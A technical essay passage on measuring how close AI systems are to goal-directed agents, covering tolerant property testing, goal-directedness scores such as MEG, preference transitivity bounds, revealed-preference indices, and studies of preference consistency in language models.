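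Building a tolerant tester from a distance estimate is easier than the reverse. If the estimate's error is less than half the gap between the thresholds, the tester can accept when the estimate falls below their midpoint. Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025), in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, describe tolerant testing and distance estimation as equivalent up to small factors.

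For the reference set of 2^200 planners, a tolerant test needs only 44 more histories than an exact one. The exact test requires some agent to match the policy on all 466 sampled histories, while the tolerant test draws 510 and accepts if some agent disagrees with the policy on at most 10. A network that acts like one of the agents on 99% of histories will disagree with that agent on about 5 of the 510 on average, and the test will reject it at most about 2% of the time. If a policy is 0.3-far from the set, each agent disagrees with it on at least 153 of the 510 on average. The chance that a given agent disagrees on 10 or fewer is below e⁻¹⁴¹, so the chance that any of the 2^200 agents does is below 0.1.

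Estimating the distance to within 0.05, whatever it is, takes more. By a standard tail bound (Hoeffding's inequality),

m ≥ (201 ln 2 + ln 3)/(2 × 0.05²)

histories suffice, which is about 28,100. Like the ordinary sampling tester, both procedures are infeasible to run.

### What tolerance can cost

Tolerant testing sometimes requires many more queries than standard testing. Fischer and Fortnow (2004), in *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, constructed a property that a standard tester can test with a constant number of queries for any fixed ε, but that no tolerant tester can test with a constant number.

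Fischer and Fortnow encode a hidden string x of n bits in two ways. The Hadamard code uses 2^n bits to record whether each subset of x's bits contains an odd number of ones. The long code uses 2^(2^n) bits to record the value at x of every yes-or-no function of n bits. They then choose a requirement on x that is hard to check from the Hadamard code alone, such as having ones in exactly half its places. Checking it from the long code is easy, because whether x meets the requirement is a yes-or-no function of x, so the long code contains the answer.

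An object has the property if it consists of 2^(2^n) identical copies of the Hadamard code of some x that meets the requirement, followed by one long code of the same x. The ordinary tester checks that the copies agree, that each part is a valid code, that both parts encode the same string, and that the long code indicates this string meets the requirement. For fixed ε, each check takes a constant number of queries.

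The long code makes up only 1/(2^n + 1) of the object, which is under 0.1% when n is 10. Overwriting it with zeros therefore leaves the object very close to the property, so a tolerant tester must still accept. But the tester can then use only the Hadamard copies, and Fischer and Fortnow chose the requirement so that no constant number of queries to them is enough. Their second construction replaces the long code with a probabilistically checkable proof (a proof that an algorithm can check by reading a few random places). For that construction, a tolerant tester needs a number of queries that grows as a power of the object's length.

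A similar case can be built for agents. Suppose that every planner in the reference set, after 200 special histories, outputs the 200 bits of its own world model and goal. An ordinary tester can read those bits, run the planner they describe on four random histories, and compare its actions with the system's. A policy 0.3-far from the set passes with probability at most 0.7⁴ = 0.24. The test takes 204 queries and four runs of one planner, with no search through 2^200 candidates. But suppose the special histories carry very little weight. A system that plans perfectly but outputs only zeros after them is still close to the set, so a tolerant tester has to accept it and can't rely on those bits. The 510-history test would still work, but it requires searching the candidates, so tolerance in this example mainly adds computing time rather than queries.

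Testers that spread their queries evenly are less prone to this problem. If an object is at distance δ from the property, each query has probability δ of landing where it differs from the nearest object with the property, so q queries all miss with probability at least 1 − qδ. This is why the original 466-history tester already accepts policies within about 0.0008 of an agent.

In dense graphs, evenly distributed queries are enough for tolerant testing. A tester can pick random vertices and look at all the edges between them. Fischer and Newman proved that every graph property testable with a number of queries independent of the graph's size also has a distance estimator whose number of queries is independent of that size. *Polynomial Property Testing* (2025) states the result formally. For any α and ε, the estimator accepts graphs that are α-close to the property and rejects graphs that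 are (α + ε)-far from it.

Fischer and Newman's proof bounded the number of queries by a tower of exponentials, which is far too large to be useful. *Testing versus estimation of graph properties, revisited* (2023) showed that estimating distance requires at most a double-exponential increase in queries over testing, and a single-exponential increase for properties that survive the deletion of vertices. Carenini and Seth (2026), in *Testing Implies Distance Estimation with Polynomial Loss*, have now shown that a polynomial increase is enough for dense graphs. The proofs don't carry over to policies, because relabelling a graph's vertices preserves its properties, while shuffling histories can make a planner's behaviour incoherent.

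For functions, the number of queries that tolerant testing needs is only partly known, even for a very simple property. A *k-junta* is a yes-or-no function of n inputs that depends on at most k of them, like a policy that depends on at most k of its past observations. According to Tal and Yuan (2026), in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing*, an ordinary tester needs on the order of k log k + k/ε queries, however large n is. It can reject once it has found k + 1 inputs that affect the output. A tolerant tester can't reject on that evidence, because a function very close to a k-junta may depend slightly on every input. It must determine whether some k inputs explain most of the output.

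The best known method, from Chen and colleagues, takes about 2^(k^(1/3)) queries, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Making k eight times larger multiplies the ordinary tester's queries by a little more than eight but roughly squares the tolerant tester's. A tolerant tester that must fix all its queries in advance needs about 2^√k. Nadimpalli and Patel (2024) proved matching upper and lower bounds for this case in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators*. For testers that can adapt, a large gap remains between the known upper and lower bounds. Tal and Yuan note that nobody has ruled out a polynomial number of queries even for thresholds as far apart as 0.01 and 0.49, though they did rule it out for certain thresholds that both approach 1/2 as k grows.

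### Scores that already exist

Researchers have proposed several graded scores of goal-directedness, which is one part of agency. The most fully worked out is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), introduced in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. MEG measures how much ascribing goals helps with that prediction.

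To compute it, first choose a utility function U. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, take the most random policy that reaches it. This assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does. In a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, these policies all have the same form. They choose each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q measures how much utility the action leads to and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows the policy approaches the optimum. Next, find the β whose policy π_β best predicts the real one. With m actions available at each decision, the score is

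MEG(π) = max over β of E[log π_β(action) − log(1/m)],

summed over the decisions in a run. The second term subtracts the accuracy of guessing at random.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it with probability 0.8. The best-fitting model also picks the cheese with probability 0.8, so its expected log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

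MEG is therefore a log-likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the best goal-directed model predicts the behaviour than random choice does, and larger problems can produce higher scores because they provide more evidence. If the goal is unknown, one also maximises over a class of utility functions. If utility may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the same problem as having a reference set that contains everything. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as the states of the environment.

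They tried the score in a 4-by-10 grid where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. When the goal was a single square, the optimal policy scored 37.8. With goals of two, three and four squares, optimal policies scored 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming for it. When they left the utility function open, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the optimal policies headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like policies with a narrower goal.

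In another experiment, policies took a random action some of the time. The score for the known goal was only 2.4 at 10% random actions and 0.20 at 50%. The 10% policy is within 0.1 of the optimal policy by on-policy distance, but its MEG is less than a tenth of the optimal policy's. This is probably because the model assigns lower probability to mistakes that lose more utility, whereas these policies make large and small mistakes equally often. With the utility function left open, the 10% policy scored 26.1.

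Distance also changes more smoothly than MEG. If the weights on histories are fixed and two policies differ on histories of total weight δ, then by the triangle inequality their distances to any reference set differ by at most δ. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different MEG scores, for example if they act differently in the starting state and then spend their time in different places.

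*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a different likelihood ratio. It compares two ways of generating a policy: choosing one uniformly at random, or choosing a reward function at random and then a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. The score is the probability of getting the observed policy the second way divided by the probability of getting it the first way. A policy scores highly if it is optimal for many reward functions. In a third method, only a few transitions carry reward, which should favour policies that look far ahead.

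Computing these probabilities directly is intractable, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If both methods are equally common in the training data and the classifier assigns probability p to the second, the score is p/(1 − p). They generated 10,000 small environments with 10 states and 4 actions each, and found that the most predictive feature was whether the policy stays put in some state. Policies with high scores did this less and kept more states within reach. The score depends heavily on the environment. If we averaged over all environments, as Harwood and colleagues do, every memoryless policy would be optimal equally often and have a score of 1.

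Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, using a training signal from either every token or only one or ten random tokens per sequence. A classifier reading the models' activations could tell the resulting models apart, even on a second set of problems. This is evidence that the training signal leaves a detectable trace, but Xu and Rivera assumed, without testing, that a sparse signal makes a model more goal-directed.

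Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead use a performance ratio:

(actual return − random return) / (best return given the system's capabilities − random return).

The denominator is meant to separate a system that can't do a task from one that doesn't try. One of their tasks asks a model to build the tallest two-block tower, using noisy measurements of each block's height. They first measure how accurately the model estimates heights when that is its only job, then simulate the towers it would build with that accuracy. If, for illustration, random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated ones 18 cm and the real ones 17 cm, the score would be (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

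They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which is some evidence that the score captures a stable trait. But the score is accurate only if the subtasks reveal what a model can do. If a model doesn't make a full effort on the subtasks either, the denominator is too small and the score too high.

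*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how far a system is from agent-structured. The researchers had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk to a goal square in grids it could see in full, and counted the share of its moves that were optimal. The share that were not optimal is in effect the on-policy distance to the set of optimal policies. This distance rose from 0.027 on 7-by-7 grids to 0.213 on 15-by-15 grids, and from 0 on open grids to 0.334 in mazes.

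Arghal and colleagues then changed the reference set. They trained a small network to decode the model's picture of the grid from its activations, and computed which moves would be optimal if that picture were accurate. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded grid, compared with about 87% on the real one, so the model was slightly further from the new reference set than from the old one. However, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That may be right, but some wrong moves would also be optimal on an unrelated grid by chance, since two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal on an open grid.

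Allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal raised the share of optimal moves above the real-grid figure. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a move counts as optimal whenever it is optimal for at least one candidate, adding candidates enlarges the reference set and cannot increase the distance.

A distance can also miss a pattern in the errors. In grids with a key that served no purpose, 97.2% of the model's moves were optimal, but 75% of the suboptimal moves went towards the key. A likelihood-based score with the key as the goal might detect this pattern.

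### One example, three rankings

The ten-step example shows how much the choice of score matters. The first action alone decides success. The agent g always succeeds, and a random policy succeeds half the time. For MEG, utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For the performance ratio, we assume every policy has the capabilities of g.

| Policy | Distance from g, random step of a run | MEG | Performance ratio |
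|---|---|---|---|
| The agent g | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Wrong first action after observing 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite action at the last step | 0.1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Wrong first action every time | 0.1 | 0.69 | −1 |

The policy that is wrong after observing 1 is the closest of the three to g by distance, but the least goal-directed by MEG, because it is right exactly half the time and the best-fitting β is zero. The policy that always fails has the maximum MEG score, because failing so reliably is as unlikely by chance as succeeding, but it has the lowest performance ratio. The last nine actions have no effect on success, so they don't affect MEG or the performance ratio, while distance counts them as much as the first action.

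The scores differ because one measures how often a policy acts like g, another how well this goal explains the policy's actions, and the third how much of the achievable success the policy gets. An approximate selection theorem for one score wouldn't automatically yield a theorem for another.

### Whether the number depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and different observers may reasonably choose different models.

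Rajcic and Søgaard begin with odd cases, such as a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. MEG gives every policy a score of zero here, because it assigns no goal-directedness towards things a system can't affect. Every policy is also at distance zero from the optimal policies, because all policies are optimal, but a distance of zero counts as fully agent-like. To avoid calling everything an agent, we would have to leave out goals that every policy satisfies equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard regard problems of this sort as easy to fix.

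Their main argument is about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. An observer can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and it is hard to say in general which version the system is pursuing. Other agents make this harder, because when two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The observer must then make assumptions about their strategies before calculating anything.

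They argue that looking inside a system isn't enough to determine its goal, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, but this is fairly weak evidence that the weights lack that information. Running each network on examples from both tasks should usually reveal which one it learned, so the failure may only show that raw weights are a poor representation for comparing networks.

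I think it would be premature to conclude that declaring the reference set and the weights in advance answers quite a lot of this, so we can return to the cheese example.

Suppose one reference set contains the policies that go to any cheese, a second contains those that go only to brie, and histories in which the only cheese is cheddar have total weight 0.05. A mouse that ignores cheddar and otherwise goes straight to the brie is at distance 0 from the second set and 0.05 from the first. If cheddar never appears, the mouse is at distance 0 from both, and its behaviour doesn't favour either description. The same method separates a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants yellow things, provided some histories contain yellow things that aren't cheese. Once the sets and weights are fixed, two observers will get the same numbers, apart from sampling error.

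We can also bound how much the observers' choices affect the distance. Suppose two people declare different reference sets, but every member of each set is within η of some member of the other. By the triangle inequality, the distances they report for any policy differ by at most η. If their weights also differ, and a share t of the total weight has to be moved to turn one person's weights into the other's, the difference grows by at most t. When η is 0.02 and t is 0.03, the distances differ by at most 0.05, so a policy at 0.4 for one person is at least 0.35 for the other and can't be a near-agent for either.

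Competing mice are harder to handle because someone has to decide which policies count as good play against an opponent that adapts, and working that out may be intractable. The distance is still well defined if the weights are fixed.

Rajcic and Søgaard would probably accept much of this. They ask researchers to foreground the assumptions behind existing measures, which declaring the sets and weights does, and they don't call the measures themselves misguided. MacDermott and colleagues similarly describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching how systems behave in realistic simulations, but choosing the simulations means choosing weights.

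Their objection still holds when the reference sets are far apart. If one person counts thermostats as agents and another counts only systems that plan many steps ahead, η may be too large for the bound to be informative. Both people can measure their distances correctly and still disagree about whether a system is nearly an agent.

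## When few failed checks imply closeness

Once we specify a reference set and weights, we can measure a system's distance from the set. But we need a theorem to give us reason to expect that a system that performs well will be close to it. One of the simplest models for such a theorem concerns linear functions, the case Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld started with.

### The linearity test

Let f be a function that takes n bits and returns one bit. It is *linear* if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y, where we add bit strings place by place and 1 + 1 = 0. The linear functions are the parities, each of which returns 1 exactly when an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset of the input are 1.

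The Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test picks x and y at random and uses three queries to check whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). A linear function always passes. Bellare and colleagues proved in 1995 that a function at distance ε from the nearest linear function fails with probability at least ε. Raskhodnikova (2020) gives a short proof in *Sublinear Algorithms*.

Relabel the output 0 as +1 and the output 1 as −1, so that the check passes when f(x)·f(y)·f(x + y) = 1. For each parity p, let c_p be the average of f(x)·p(x) over all x. Agreements contribute +1 and disagreements −1, so c_p is 1 minus twice the distance from f to p. The function f equals the sum of all the parities, each multiplied by its c_p. It follows that the squares of the c_p add up to 1. It also follows that the average of f(x)·f(y)·f(x + y) is the sum of their cubes, because every term that mixes different parities averages to zero.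 Hence

Pr[pass] = 1/2 + 1/2 · Σ c_p³ ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 · max c_p.

The largest c_p belongs to the nearest parity and equals 1 − 2ε, so the right-hand side is 1 − ε.

For example, the function that returns 1 only when both of its two input bits are 1 differs from the constant 0 on a quarter of inputs, and no parity is closer. The function fails the check for 6 of the 16 choices of x and y, a rate of 3/8. Repeating the check 2/ε times detects an ε-far function with probability at least 0.86. For ε = 0.01, this takes 200 checks, or 600 queries, whether f has 20 input bits or 2,000.

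Because each of the test's three queries is uniformly distributed, its failure rate is also at most three times the distance, or 3ε. Kopparty and Saraf point out in *Tolerant Linearity Testing and Locally Testable Codes* that the test estimates the distance up to a constant factor. Tolerant testing of linearity thus avoids the many extra queries that tolerance may require for juntas.

Whether few failed checks imply closeness depends on the weights. Kopparty and Saraf extend the result to some non-uniform distributions, but their queries have to follow the same distribution that defines the distance. Otherwise a function could fail because of inputs that have almost no weight. They meet this requirement when, for instance, the input bits are independent and not too biased. It would be harder to meet for histories, because combining two likely histories may give one that never occurs.

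### Robust characterisations and a template

A function is linear if and only if it passes every check of the linearity equation. But an exact characterisation can still be useless for testing. For example, a list of bits is constant if and only if every entry equals the next one. A list of a million bits whose first half is 0 and second half is 1 fails only one of these 999,999 checks, even though half its entries must change to make it constant. Comparing random pairs of entries works much better. If a share δ of the entries differ from the majority, a random pair disagrees with probability 2δ(1 − δ), which is at least δ.

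Rubinfeld and Sudan called a characterisation *robust* if an object that fails only a small share of the checks must be close to one that passes them all. The linearity equation and comparisons of random pairs are robust, but comparisons of neighbours aren't.

An approximate selection theorem could have the following form. (This is a construction from the theorems of property testing, and nobody has published it for agents.) Let q(π) be the share of checks that a policy π fails and r(π) its regret. We need two inequalities,

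q(π) ≤ r(π)/c and d(π, G) ≤ φ(q(π)),

where c is a positive number and φ is a function that shrinks to zero with its argument. The inequality on the left requires failed checks to cost performance, at a rate of at least c. The one on the right is robustness. Together they give d(π, G) ≤ φ(r(π)/c), which bounds the distance from the agents by the regret. For linearity, φ(q) = q.

The original proof by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also offers a possible way to establish robustness. It builds the nearby linear function with a self-corrector, which sets the value at x to the most common value of f(x + y) − f(y) over all y. For agents, we would want a repair procedure that turns a policy with few failures into a real agent while changing few of its actions.

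### Consistent preferences

Consistent preferences, which are a part of agency, have a robust characterisation, but nobody has one for agency as a whole. We fix n options in advance, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories, and have the system choose between every two of them. The choices form a *tournament*, a graph with an arrow between every pair of options. They fit a ranking exactly when the tournament is *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

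To check this, we only need to look for cyclic triples, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any longer cycle contains three consecutive options A, B and C, where A beats B and B beats C. Either C beats A, which completes a cyclic triple, or A beats C, and we can skip B to get a shorter cycle. Repeating this always ends in a cyclic triple. The distance from a tournament to consistent preferences is the share of pairs we must reverse to make it transitive.

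Suppose a system ranks 100 options and follows the ranking except that it prefers the last option to the first. This changes 1 of the 4,950 pairs. Each of the other 98 options forms a cyclic triple with those two, because the first beats it, it beats the last, and the last beats the first. So 98 of the 161,700 triples are cyclic, or about 0.06%. Reversing the choice between two neighbours in the ranking would create no cyclic triples, since the result is a different ranking.

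With n options, each pair belongs to n − 2 triples, so reversing a fraction δ of the pairs in a ranking makes at most a fraction 3δ of the triples cyclic. The 100-option example reaches this limit.

Robustness needs the opposite direction, that a tournament far from transitive has many cyclic triples. Fox and Sudakov (2008), in *Unavoidable patterns*, proved that if making a tournament transitive requires reversing at least εn² pairs, then it has at least cε²n³ cyclic triples, and their argument gives c = 1/729. So if making a tournament transitive requires reversing a share δ of its pairs, at least δ²/486 of its triples are cyclic.

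The bound has to be quadratic. Fox and Sudakov show this by dividing the options into tiers, where every option beats all those in lower tiers. Each tier consists of three equal groups that beat one another in a cycle. With 495 options in five tiers, only 0.9% of triples are cyclic, but 4.5% of pairs need reversing. Doubling the number of tiers roughly halves the share of pairs that need reversing and quarters the share of triples that are cyclic.

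The constant 1/486 is too small to be much use with real data, since the resulting bound rules out no distance when 1% of triples are cyclic. Elementary counting gives a better constant. The argument doesn't come from a published paper, so here are the steps.

1. Order the options by their number of wins, w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ wₙ. Call a choice an *upset* if the option earlier in this order wins, and let its length be the number of places between the two options.
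2. A triple that isn't cyclic has exactly one option that beats the other two. The number of cyclic triples is therefore t = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2.
3. Let Pₖ be the number of upsets in which one of the first k options beats one of the rest. The first k options have k(k − 1)/2 wins among themselves, so Pₖ = w₁ + … + wₖ − k(k − 1)/2. Rewriting t in terms of the Pₖ gives t = 1/2 · Σ Pₖ(1 + wₖ₊₁ − wₖ), which is at least half the sum of the Pₖ.
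4. An upset of length ℓ contributes to exactly ℓ of the Pₖ, so t is at least half the total length of the upsets. Fewer than n pairs have any given length, so m upsets have a total length of at least m²/(2n). Hence t ≥ m²/(4n), or m ≤ 2√(nt).

Reversing every upset leaves a transitive tournament. In terms of shares, if τ is the share of cyclic triples, then

δ ≤ √(8τ/3) ≈ 1.63√τ.

Equivalently, τ is at least 3δ²/8. The constant 3/8 is close to the best possible. If a system flips a coin for each of a large number of pairs, about a quarter of the triples are cyclic and nearly half the pairs need reversing, so τ is about δ².

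This gives a simple tester: draw 16/(3δ²) random triples and reject if any is cyclic. It accepts every ranking, and it rejects a tournament at distance δ or more with probability at least 0.86. Each triple takes three queries, so the total is 16/δ² queries, regardless of the number of options. For δ = 0.1 that is about 1,600 queries, compared with about 290,000 using the constant 1/486. Bender and Ron had already shown in *Testing Properties of Directed Graphs* that 1/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to test whether a directed graph has no cycles, which for a tournament is equivalent to being transitive.

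The tester needs few queries because it can query any pair of options. In a sparse graph, each option is compared directly with only a few others. Czumaj, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Near-Linear Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity*, studied testers that can follow the arrows out of an option but can't look up the arrows into it. They proved that for any η > 0 there is a fixed distance at which the tester needs on the order of n^(1−η) queries, which is almost as many as there are options when η is small. Records of what a system happened to choose may be closer to this case than to a full tournament.

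To complete the template, cyclic choices must lose the system money. The usual argument is the money pump. Suppose a trader repeatedly draws three options at random and asks the system to choose between each pair. If the choices form a cycle, the trader leads the system around it, charging a small fee for each swap to a preferred option, until the system is back at its starting option and has lost one unit of money. If they don't, the system loses nothing. The average loss per round, the system's regret r, is therefore the share of triples that are cyclic, and reversing at most a fraction 1.63√r of the system's choices would make them fit a ranking. For a system that loses money in one round in a thousand, that fraction is at most 5.2%.

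This is a modest approximate selection theorem for a game designed to make it true. The theorem also assumes that the system's choice between two options never depends on what came before. A system that remembers its trades can refuse the last swap and keep its money, but still give cyclic answers when asked to compare the options.

### Indices from economics

Economists have measured distance from rational choice since the 1970s, often using data on purchases. A purchase is *revealed preferred* to any bundle of goods that would have cost no more on the same day. Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of such comparisons leads from bundle x to bundle y, then x can't have been cheaper than y on the day the shopper bought y. By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function if and only if it satisfies GARP.

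*Afriat's efficiency index*, also known as the critical cost efficiency index, measures how much we must relax the axiom. We count x as revealed preferred to y only if y cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent on x. The index is the largest e for which the purchases satisfy the relaxed axiom. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) describes the index as the distance of a data set from exact rationalisability.

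For example, suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £2 on Monday, and a shopper spends £10 on two apples and four loaves. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends £10 on four apples and two loaves. Each bundle would have cost only £8 on the day the shopper bought the other, so each is revealed preferred to the other. The contradiction disappears when e falls to 0.8, so the index is 0.8. Loosely speaking, the shopper behaved like someone who wastes up to a fifth of the budget. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) mentions one defect, which is that the index can equal 1 even though GARP fails, if a comparison holds with exact equality.

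The *Houtman–Maks index* is the smallest number of observations we must discard so that the rest are consistent. For the shopper, we must discard one of the two observations. The index is a Hamming distance, like the distances in property testing, because we could instead replace the discarded choices with ones that fit the same utility function as the rest.

Apesteguia and Ballester proposed the *swaps index* in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015). For a given ranking, each observation is scored by the number of available options ranked above the chosen one, and the scores are added up, weighted by how often each observation occurs. The index is the smallest total across all rankings. Choosing the worst of five options therefore counts as four swaps, while the Houtman–Maks index would treat it as one bad observation.

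| Index | What it measures | Hamming distance? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat's efficiency index | How far budgets must shrink | No | Fast |
| Houtman–Maks index | Observations to discard | Yes | NP-hard |
| Swaps index | Better options passed over | Only if every choice is between two options | NP-hard |

When every choice is between two options, the Houtman–Maks and swaps indices both reduce to the number of pairs we must reverse to make the tournament transitive. Finding this number exactly is NP-hard, but counting cyclic triples is easy, and we can use the count to get a rough estimate of the distance from the bounds τ/3 ≤ δ ≤ 1.63√τ.

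Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, observe that work building on Afriat, Varian, and Houtman and Maks has no formal result connecting a small violation of the axioms to a nearby rational utility function. They prove several such results, including one for lotteries over d + 1 prizes. Each lottery is assigned a number α such that the person considers it equally good to receive the best prize with probability α and the worst prize otherwise. Expected utility theory requires the α of a mixture of two lotteries to be the same mixture of their α values. If this holds to within ε for every mixture, the person's preferences have a utility function within dε of an expected-utility one, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Conversely, preferences whose utility function is within ε of an expected-utility one satisfy the requirement to within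 4ε.

A well-known inconsistency shows how small ε can be. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No expected-utility maximiser would make both choices. Under one published estimate of how people weigh probabilities, Chambers and Echenique find that raising the 25% to 27% is enough to restore consistency.

These theorems resemble the linearity theorem, and Chambers and Echenique draw some of their techniques from work on the same equation, f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), for real numbers. But these theorems allow every check to fail slightly, while the linearity test allows a few checks to fail badly. Unlike the tournament bound, they also assume that preferences are exactly transitive. A theorem about trained systems would probably have to allow for both slight failures in every check and bad failures in a few.

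### Measurements on language models

Several studies have applied these ideas to language models. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) computed Afriat's index from 25 budget decisions in each of several domains and found that GPT-3.5 was highly but not perfectly consistent. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) adapted GARP and the index to survey answers by giving models the same survey several times, with a different but overlapping set of permitted answers each time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such results vary with the prompt, model, model version and domain, and a prompt is only an analogue of a budget.

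In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders and combining the answers. An adaptive procedure selected the pairs. In randomly sampled triples, the probability of a preference cycle fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% for the largest. A single utility scale with random noise also predicted held-out choices better for larger models.

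Coin flips would give a cycle rate of 25%, so a rate under 1% is a strong result. If the sampled triples are representative, the bound above implies that reversing fewer than 17% of the choices would make them fit a ranking. The true figure may be much lower, but the tiered example shows that 4.5% is possible. Cycle rates also depend on the task. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge which of two long answers to a question was better, and found that they violated transitivity at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. At a rate of 15.3%, at least 5.1% of the judgments would have to change to fit a ranking.

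Combining answers can hide inconsistency. Suppose a model follows a ranking on half the pairs and picks whichever option comes first on the other half. Averaging over both orders turns the second half into ties, and if we break them in line with the ranking, there are no cycles. But the model goes against the ranking in one of the two orders on each of those pairs, so its behavioural distance from following the ranking is 0.25 if we count every prompt equally.

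In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models choose the worse of two moral violations. They tested each model on seven moral principles, at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which made 60 sets of choices. They read the choice probabilities from the first word of the answer, without letting the models reason first. In 36 of the 60 sets, the more likely choices fitted a ranking, but in only 8 did the model follow the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. A mixture of several rankings could explain 13 sets. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or which choices violated it, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

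When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all severities and orders, four of the five models appeared to have consistent and very similar rankings. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. This is a serious problem for studies that pool answers before testing for consistency. But the individual results are better than they may look. Choosing between each pair of seven principles by coin flip would fit a ranking in only about one set in 400, and pass rates don't measure how close a failed set is to passing, which may be a single reversal.

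Pooling can also create cycles. Suppose a model follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3, although each ranking is consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) that something like this happens in real models. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks, including moral dilemmas, jokes and city populations. Random noise around one ranking could not explain the inconsistencies, even with the prompt and order held fixed, and a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, though their method becomes less reliable at around five.

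Such a model may be far from every single ranking but close to some mixture of rankings. Mixtures form a larger reference set, so being close to it is weaker evidence that the model has one stable goal.

A model's distance from a ranking can also depend on the setting in which questions are asked. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, posing the same questions either plainly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same across settings, but finer rankings within a topic changed. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region the model treats as equal to one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A model might therefore be close to a ranking in each setting but further from any single ranking across all of them,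 and the overall distance depends on how much weight each setting gets.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when an option improves. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, which gave 100 usable "ladders". They then had models choose between every version and 30 fixed statements. If a model is consistent, the curve showing how often it chooses the ladder statement should never fall as the statement improves. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the curves met this condition on average, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

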